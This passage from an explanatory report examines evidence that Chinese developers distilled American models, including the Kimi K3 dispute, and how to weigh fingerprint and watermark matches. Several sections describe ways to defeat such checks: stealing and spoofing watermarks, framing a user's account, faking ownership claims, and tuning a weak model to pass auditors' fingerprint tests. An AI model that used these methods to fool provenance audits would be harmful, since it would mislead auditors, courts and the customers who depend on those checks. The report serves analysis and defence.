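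Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of running its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect conversations for training. But a reseller might choose the same models just because customers in China can't easily buy them elsewhere. Ownership papers would be better evidence of the link to MiniMax than the list of models is, and finding the service's conversations in MiniMax's training data would support the claim about the service's purpose.

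### Customers who received another model's answers

Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded some Kimi customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as Kimi's, so some of the requests in the logs came from people who didn't know they were using Claude. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests, the vast majority to Claude's Opus models, through a network of 5,380 accounts. If Moonshot spread the requests evenly, each account sent about 56, or fewer than six a day. Traffic volume, which made Alibaba's accounts conspicuous, would have been little help in spotting these accounts.

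According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did something similar, but only for selected customers who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code. An auditor who tested DeepSeek with questions from an ordinary chat program would probably have missed it. Xiaomi also sent its customers' conversations to Claude, but Anthropic found no sign that the company gave them Claude's answers.

The service claim was false for the relayed requests, since customers chose one developer's model and received another's answers. Relaying can also mislead an investigator testing for distillation. Suppose the investigator sends 1,000 questions to the Kimi service and the host relays 200 of them to Claude. Those 200 answers would be in Claude's style even if Moonshot had never trained a model on Claude's output. When a developer has released the weights, the investigator can avoid this problem by running the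 model privately.

Also, not all relayed requests become training examples. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of the relayed exchanges and built a system to prepare training data from them. The figure of 300,000 is the number of requests Moonshot relayed, which could be much larger than the number it trained on.

### Whether training used the answers

A developer can send a rival's model millions of requests without training on the answers, for instance when its programmers use the model to write software. The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code both for writing software and for distillation. Anthropic says that Zhipu used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade answers from another American company's model. Anthropic also attributes over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June to Zhipu, most of them for cleaning up text that Zhipu had already collected.

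When Claude grades a student model's answers, it can still influence the student, because reinforcement learning can reward the answers Claude prefers. The student then learns from Claude's judgments without training on its wording, so tests that look for a teacher's style would probably miss the influence. A count of exchanges doesn't distinguish grading from training on Claude's text.

In February, Anthropic inferred the purpose of the queries largely from their volume, repetition and subject matter. Its September claims are more specific. It says that Alibaba converted Claude's reasoning into training data and used it for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and that SenseTime used Claude to write the software for its distillation project and to launch and monitor training runs. If SenseTime did this, Anthropic's logs may contain the training code, which would be far better evidence than a suspicious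 pattern of queries, but Anthropic published its conclusions without the code.

OpenAI calls the activity it saw "consistent with" distillation, which leaves open whether anyone trained a model on the results. The agencies name both the source models and the models they say were trained on them, but their dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. They say that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, which they date to early 2025. The 12 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, too late to have helped train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give.

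The accused company's training data would provide the best evidence. A court or auditor with access to that data and the provider's logs could search for long answers that appear in both. Matches would show that the provider's answers reached the training data, even if the company had bought them from a reseller. They would still need to check that the company used that data to train the disputed model.

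### How much the answers contributed

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the amount of data doesn't reliably indicate how much it affected the student model. Ten billion tokens would be only 0.5% of the 2 trillion Meta used to train Llama 2, but a thousand examples can be enough for useful fine-tuning. Even a huge amount of data may add little to what the student has already learned.

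To measure directly how much the teacher model's answers contributed, a developer would train two versions of the same model, one with those answers and one without. If the first solved 70% of a set of coding problems and the second 64%, the answers would account for six percentage points. An outsider can't run this comparison without the developer's other training data and a lot of computing power.

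Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It is therefore plausible that distillation contributed a lot to Qwen and Kimi, but this research didn't measure its effect on either. In February, Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and used the same report to argue for export controls, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

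Similar performance doesn't show whether one model was distilled from another either. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. A Chinese model might match an American one because its developer distilled the American model, found better training methods, or did both.

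### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, the company claimed K3 was on par with leading Western models such as Claude Fable 5, and accusations of distillation followed immediately. On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Fable, on a large scale. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that he also said Moonshot had built an internal platform to do it.

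Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that some outside experts called the accusations "political" or "reckless" and complained that the officials had not justified them. Others pointed to K3's technical innovations, though a developer can innovate and also distil a rival's model. Several noted that a model's output isn't copyrighted, which matters for whether Moonshot broke the law but not for where K3's abilities came from.

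Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. He joked that Moonshot must have set a world record by training a new frontier model in 15 days. He didn't say whether Moonshot had trained on answers from older Claude models.

The timing makes it very unlikely that Fable's answers were used in most of K3's training. But a developer can spend months on the main training and add a rival's answers near the end. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Two weeks could therefore be enough to collect some of Fable's answers and fine-tune on them. If Fable was already available in June, Moonshot had more than two weeks.

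K3's reported tendency to call itself Claude is also weak evidence, and relaying is another possible explanation for it. Moonshot might have relayed a Kimi user's question to Claude and returned Claude's answer, in which case the name would have been correct. The tests comparing K3's answers with Claude's and GPT's are also inconclusive.

The two most detailed official accounts disagree about Fable. In September, the agencies wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic reported the same month that its distillation findings concern campaigns against Opus-class models, and that Moonshot's relayed requests went mainly to Opus. It said that only one of its misuse cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and it mentioned an attempt on Fable only in Zhipu's case.

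The published records are better evidence that Moonshot collected answers from Opus than that it collected them from Fable. Xian's objection about timing is much weaker against a claim about Opus, because Anthropic's count of Moonshot's exchanges begins in May, at least six weeks before K3's release. However, the agencies may have had information that Anthropic didn't publish, or Moonshot may have obtained Fable's answers from a reseller.

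## Weighing a match: false positives, forgery and combined evidence

Before naming a source, an investigator has to consider how likely it is that the match is accidental or forged. Even a good test can produce mostly false matches if few of the models tested are real copies.

### From a test result to a probability

Suppose a developer tests 20,000 public models for descent from its model M, and 100 of them do descend from it. The test has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it will flag 95 of the 100 derived models and 199 of the other 19,900. Only 95 of the 294 matches, or 32%, are right. Taking the 1% false positive rate to mean that a match is 99% certain to be right is a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

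The same calculation is easier to reuse in terms of odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{derived})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{not derived})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which Mosteller and Wallace used for the *Federalist* essays. A match has a ratio of 95% to 1%, or 95, so the odds rise from 1 to 199 to 95 to 199. A negative result has a ratio of 5% to 99%, which divides the odds by about 20. If evasion cuts the true positive rate to 35%, both results become weaker:

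| True positive rate | Chance that a match is right | A match multiplies the odds by | A negative result divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 32% | 95 | 20 |
| 35% | 15% | 35 | 1.5 |

Concealment weakens negative results most. Finding no match nearly clears a suspect who isn't hiding anything, but it is very weak evidence about one who may be. It can be even weaker for planted fingerprints, given the attacks by Nasery and colleagues.

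Published tests differ by about as much as the two rows of the table. Based on Shao and colleagues' benchmark results at a 1% false positive rate, a match from HuRef, which compares weights, would multiply the odds by 94. A match from Model Equality Testing, which compares answers, would multiply them by 36.

The starting odds of 1 to 199 suit a search through thousands of models. A developer who already has good evidence against one company, such as account records, might start at 1 to 3. A match with a ratio of 35 would then make descent about 92% likely. But the reason for suspicion must be independent of what the test measures. A developer who became suspicious because a chatbot sounded like M, and then tested how much it sounded like M, would be counting the same evidence twice.

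### Reporting the ratio

Forensic scientists often report the likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds to the court, which hears the rest of the evidence. Guidance published in 2015 by the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes includes an example scale for putting ratios into words. A ratio of 2 to 10 gives "weak" support, 10 to 100 "moderate", 100 to 1,000 "moderately strong", 1,000 to 10,000 "strong", and 10,000 to a million "very strong". A match in either row of the table would give moderate support.

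This approach suits provenance claims because it makes the investigator state an alternative explanation. It is harder to apply here than in DNA work, where laboratories have large collections of profiles from the general population. There are far fewer language models, many are related to one another, and new ones appear every month.

### Choosing the controls

The likelihood ratio depends on the alternative explanation being considered. Suppose M is a fine-tuned Llama model, and a test result occurs for 80% of M's descendants, 40% of its siblings (other models fine-tuned from the same Llama), and 0.1% of unrelated models. The ratio is 800 against an unrelated model but only 2 against a sibling. An investigator therefore needs controls that include siblings, models trained on similar data, and models trained on M's published answers.

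The number of controls also limits the ratio. If none of $n$ independent controls matches, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. With thirty controls and no matches, the rate could still be 10%, so the investigator can't justify a ratio much above 10. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 controls. Thirty fine-tuned versions of one base model aren't independent, so they would count for little more than one control.

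Investigators also need to test controls under the same conditions as the suspect. *SELF* used REEF, which compares models' internal responses, to measure the similarity between Llama 2 7B and seven unrelated models. The scores were 0.19 to 0.24 on TruthfulQA questions but 0.59 to 0.68 on SST2, a collection of film-review sentences. An investigator who set a threshold of 0.5 using TruthfulQA and then tested on SST2 would wrongly link all seven to Llama 2 7B.

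The same problem affects text. Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters into human and machine-written documents. A simple detector based on token probabilities, set to flag 1% of unaltered human documents, flagged 98% of the altered human ones. Removing the characters brought the false positive rate back to 1%. When they altered only the machine texts, the detector's AUROC appeared to rise from 0.75 to nearly 1, but it was 0.58 when they altered both groups. Shortening a text can also cause false positives. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, the detector RADAR flagged 61% of those cut to 50 words.

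An investigator should fix the threshold before seeing the suspect's score. Shill and Nandi set their thresholds using half of the human documents and tested them on the other half, where the detectors wrongly flagged 1.1% of documents in one collection and 0.9% in the other. *SELF* instead reports its accuracy, 99.6%, at the threshold that scored best on the same benchmark. That probably made little difference, because accuracy stayed above 99% at nearby thresholds, but choosing a threshold this way could matter much more with only a few models.

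Running many tests also makes a false match more likely. Someone who runs 20 independent tests on an innocent model, each with a 1% false positive rate, has an 18% chance of at least one match. The usual correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need a false positive rate of 0.05% to keep the overall rate below 1%. In the search of 20,000 models, the base rate of 1 in 200 already accounts for the number of models, but not for running several tests on each and reporting the best result.

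### Forged watermarks

A false positive rate measures only accidental matches, not those someone creates on purpose. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, forged green-list watermarks without the key. They collected 30,000 answers from a watermarked model, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's API prices in January 2024. They then compared how often each token followed the preceding ones in these answers and in another model's unmarked text. If "grey" follows certain words 6% of the time in marked text and 2% in unmarked text, it is probably on the green list after those words. An attacker can then make their own model favour such tokens while writing anything they choose.

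In tests of the main scheme, over 80% of the forged texts were of good quality and passed as watermarked when the detector was set to a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The attack worked equally well on harmful requests. One of the watermarked models refused every such request, so a forger could make it appear to have written text it would have refused to write. The experiments used models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and didn't include SynthID-Text.

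The possibility of forgery limits how high the likelihood ratio can go. Suppose a watermark test flags 95% of M's texts and 0.1% of other texts, which gives a likelihood ratio of 950. Now suppose that, if M didn't write the text, there is a 5% chance that someone tried to forge its watermark, with an 80% chance of success. The probability of a match when M didn't write the text rises to about 4.1%, and the ratio falls to 23. Even a test with no accidental errors would reach only 24, so once forgery is plausible, lowering the p-value from one in a thousand to one in a billion barely strengthens the evidence.

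*RLSpoofer* (2026) describes an easier kind of forgery, "piggyback" spoofing, in which someone makes small edits to text that really is watermarked. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in an answer about a medicine would leave nearly all of the watermark in place. This becomes easier the better a watermark survives editing, so *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) combines a robust watermark with a fragile one. If the robust watermark is present but the fragile one is damaged, M probably produced the text and somebody changed it afterwards.

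Attack success rates don't transfer well from one setting to another. *MarkSec* (2026) found that which attack appears best depends on the type of watermark, the required text quality and the attacker's access.

### Framing a particular user

A multi-bit watermark can carry an account number, so a forger could use one to frame a particular customer. *Pin It on Anyone* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) demonstrates this in simulation. The attacker has several accounts and knows their numbers. They compare each account's token probabilities with those of the unwatermarked model to learn which tokens that account's watermark favours. They then compare the accounts with one another to work out which tokens the victim's watermark would favour, and use a paraphraser to rewrite the text with those tokens.

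An attacker with too few accounts can't reliably frame an arbitrary user. Suppose account numbers have 16 bits, and the attacker's two accounts agree at eight positions and differ at the other eight. The attacker can tell which group of eight a token's hidden position belongs to, but not which position it is within the group. If the victim's number differs from the first account's at four positions in each group, there are $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ possibilities per group. No attack can then succeed more than once in $70 \times 70 = 4{,}900$ attempts on average. More accounts would split the positions into smaller groups.

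With 8 to 12 accounts, the decoder returned exactly the chosen number in 96% to 100% of texts for one scheme, MPAC. The rewriting also changed some of the content. Two language models rated the forged texts 2.3 to 3.2 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 3.1 to 3.6 for ordinary paraphrases. The attacker needs the unwatermarked model and full token probabilities, so the main risks are attacks on open-weight models and attacks by insiders. A provider could block the attack by hiding account numbers or token probabilities. Batorski and colleagues say nobody should treat a decoded number as conclusive on its own.

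### False claims of ownership

An accuser can also fake evidence of a match. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied image classifiers whose owners prove ownership with secret images that only their model should mislabel. A dishonest owner can train several models, then adjust each image until all of them give it the same wrong label. Other people's models will often make the same mistake. The owner publishes a dated record of the images, waits for a competitor to release a model, and then claims it was copied.

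This worked against models that did not exist when the owner prepared the images. In one test, an independent classifier with a different design and different training data matched on 94% of the images, far above the strictest threshold of 48%. The images also worked on Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, Rekognition. Liu and colleagues made successful false claims against all six ownership schemes they tried, using a middle threshold between the typical scores of independent models and real copies. They recommend that a judge set one threshold for all claims before receiving any.

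Language models have this weakness too, though the success rates may differ from those for images. HuRef's result depends on which tokens the investigator feeds in, so *SELF* used software to search for tokens that would make two unrelated models look alike. The similarity between Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B rose from 28% to 95%, without any change to either model's weights. Xiong and colleagues note that anyone who can query an unmodified model can find odd questions that seem to identify it, so several people could claim the same model. *FIT-Print* (2025) also reports successful false claims against three fingerprinting methods that test a model's responses.

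### Models tuned to pass as others

A host can forge a match by changing the model itself. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) presents GhostPrint, a way to make a weak model pass as a stronger one. The host builds its own copy of the auditor's classifier and looks for questions to which the weak model can already give answers that sound like the strong one's. It then fine-tunes the weak model on those answers. The tuned models consistently passed representative fingerprinting tests and remained useful for ordinary requests.

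The weak model only has to imitate the strong one on the auditor's questions. Zhang and colleagues prove that a small adjustment can't make one of its weight matrices behave like the strong model's on every input, but it can come close if the questions are all similar. If the questions vary along four directions with variances of 90, 8, 1 and 1, an adjustment that handles the two directions with the largest variances lowers the upper limit on the average error by 98%. Cheating is therefore harder when the auditor asks varied questions than when the auditor uses a short fixed list.

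This kind of forgery mainly weakens evidence for the service claim, where the host wants a match. When a host is accused of copying M, the investigator should worry more about a dishonest accuser. Someone could also tune a model to resemble a rival's and release it anonymously, so that the rival appears to have leaked or copied the released model.

### Commitments and neutral testing

An owner can prevent some of these disputes with a cryptographic commitment. The owner puts the watermark key, secret questions, expected answers, threshold and a copy of M's weights in a file, adds a long random number, and publishes the file's hash in a dated public record. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but any change to the file would produce a different hash.

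The date shows that the owner didn't tailor the questions to a model that came out later. Without it, a dishonest owner could search for questions that work only on the suspect, and none of the control models would match. But a commitment doesn't stop someone from preparing questions that match almost any model. To catch those, Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge try the questions on independent models and reject the claim if these match too. Training new language models for this would be very expensive, but a judge could use public ones released after the commitment.

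The judge can also choose the questions. When a fingerprint comes from an unmodified model, the judge can choose them after a dispute arises, as long as the owner has committed to the model itself. In the scheme of Xiong and colleagues, a registration authority chooses the secret key and only the judge sends the questions. This protects the accused from questions chosen to incriminate them, and keeps the host from learning the questions early.

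A neutral tester should send the questions from ordinary accounts, mixed with normal requests, and disclose them only after collecting all the answers. It also helps if whoever scores the answers doesn't know which came from the suspect and which from the controls.

Two companies can claim the same model even when neither has forged a fingerprint. In an example from Russinovich and colleagues, a second company fine-tunes developer P's model, and a third company fine-tunes the result. Both P and the second company might find their fingerprints in the final model. P can settle the dispute by showing that its fingerprint is also in the second company's version.

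### Evidence with a shared cause

When an investigator has two results, A and B, the combined ratio is

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{derived})}{P(A \mid \text{not derived})} \times \frac{P(B \mid A, \text{derived})}{P(B \mid A, \text{not derived})}$$

The second fraction is conditional on A. Multiplying the two tests' separate ratios is correct only if A doesn't make B more or less likely once we know whether the model is derived.

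Suppose an investigator runs three tests that compare a suspect's answers with M's. Each test catches 95% of derived models. Among non-derived models, 2% trained on so much of M's published text that they pass every test, and the rest pass each test 3% of the time, independently. Each test then has a false positive rate of about 4.9%, so a derived model is about 19 times as likely to pass it as a non-derived one. The chance of passing all three tests is 86% for a derived model and just over 2% for a non-derived one, a ratio of 43, which is only about twice the ratio for a single test. Multiplying the three separate ratios would give about 7,100, which is far too high because the same 2% of non-derived models pass every test.

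The same caution applies to the questions within one test. Russinovich and colleagues calculate a false positive rate of 1 in 22,000 by assuming that accidental matches on their ten questions are independent. If someone posts the questions and answers online and one in 1,000 unrelated models learns them in training, the false positive rate is at least 1 in 1,000.

Weights and account records are a better combination, because training on similar text would not create a match in either. They can still share a weakness if the accuser supplied both.

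### A worked case

Suppose a company called Harbour sells access to a chatbot, Tern. The developer of Osprey, an open-weight model, thinks Tern descends from Osprey and that Harbour has ignored the licence. Harbour says it trained Tern from scratch. The case and its numbers are invented.

The investigator first writes down the claim, that Tern's weights descend from Osprey's, and two alternatives. Harbour may have trained Tern without using Osprey, or it may have started from random weights and trained on Osprey's answers. The investigator also commits to the tests, controls and thresholds. They ask ordinary questions first, because Harbour can't easily recognise them and they reveal no secrets, and then ask the planted questions. They examine the weights last, because getting them requires a court order.

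On ordinary questions, Tern's next-token choices agree with Osprey's more than the threshold requires, so Tern passes the test. None of 60 unrelated control models passes, so the false positive rate is probably no more than 5%. The test catches 60% of known Osprey descendants, so a descendant is probably at least 12 times as likely to pass as an unrelated model. But 10 of 20 models trained on Osprey's answers also pass, so a descendant is only 1.2 times as likely to pass as a model trained that way.

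**Planted questions.** A neutral tester sends 30 of Osprey's 100 secret questions and gets none of the expected answers. This would happen 5% of the time if Tern were an undisguised copy, and almost certainly if Harbour were filtering the questions. If an investigator thinks a copier is equally likely to filter or not, a copy would give this result with a probability of about 53%. The result divides the odds that Tern is a copy by only 1.9.

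**Weights.** The court orders Harbour to give Tern's weights to an independent examiner. Plain cosine similarity with Osprey is close to zero, but matching the hidden units gives a p-value below $10^{-100}$. Together, these results suggest that someone rearranged the weights, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do. The likelihood ratio is still far below $10^{100}$, because the examiner may have mixed up two files or used faulty software. If the chance of such a mistake is 1 in 10,000, the ratio can't exceed 10,000. A second examiner could raise this limit by repeating the work from a fresh copy.

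| Evidence | Result | Likelihood ratio against training without Osprey | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Match | At least 12 | Training on Osprey's answers |
| Planted questions | No match | About 0.5 | Filtering of questions or answers |
| Cosine similarity of weights | No match | Not counted separately | Rearranged weights |
| Matching of hidden units | Match | Up to 10,000 | A mistake by the examiner, or a shared ancestor |

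Harbour could also have handed over a different model. The examiner should run the supplied model and compare its answers with those the service gave before the court order. This check would matter even more if the weights hadn't matched, because substitution would then be an obvious explanation.

### What a court or regulator could ask to see

The accuser should be able to produce the dated commitment, the raw questions and answers, and the results for every control. A court should also ask for every test the accuser tried, including those that found nothing, and for error rates measured under deliberate evasion as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Osprey's developer would have to show that Osprey didn't start from another public model, since Tern could have come from the same one.

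Harbour could be asked for its training data, copies of the model saved during training, and server logs showing which weights answered which requests. The saved copies could show Tern developing from random weights, but they aren't conclusive because such records can be forged. Liu and colleagues' proof-of-learning scheme lets a judge retrace a model's training from these records, but other researchers later forged records that passed its checks for less than the cost of the original training. A court could check Harbour's records against its bills for computing time.

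### Wording the conclusion

The investigator should use stronger wording only when the evidence is stronger. None of these statements gives the probability that Harbour copied Osprey, because that probability also depends on the court's other evidence.

- **Planted questions alone:** "Tern gave none of the expected answers. A host can filter such questions, so this is very little evidence against descent."
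- **Ordinary and planted questions:** "The results give weak support to descent from Osprey over training without it. They do not separate descent from training on Osprey's answers." The combined ratio is about 6. Multiplying is reasonable here, because filtering the secret questions wouldn't change the answers to ordinary ones.
- **Weights as well:** "The results give strong support to the claim that Tern's weights share an origin with Osprey's, over training from separate random weights, whether or not Harbour used Osprey's answers."
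- **Weights and the history of both models:** "The results give strong support to the claim that Tern descends from Osprey." This requires evidence that Osprey came first and that the two models have no other common ancestor.
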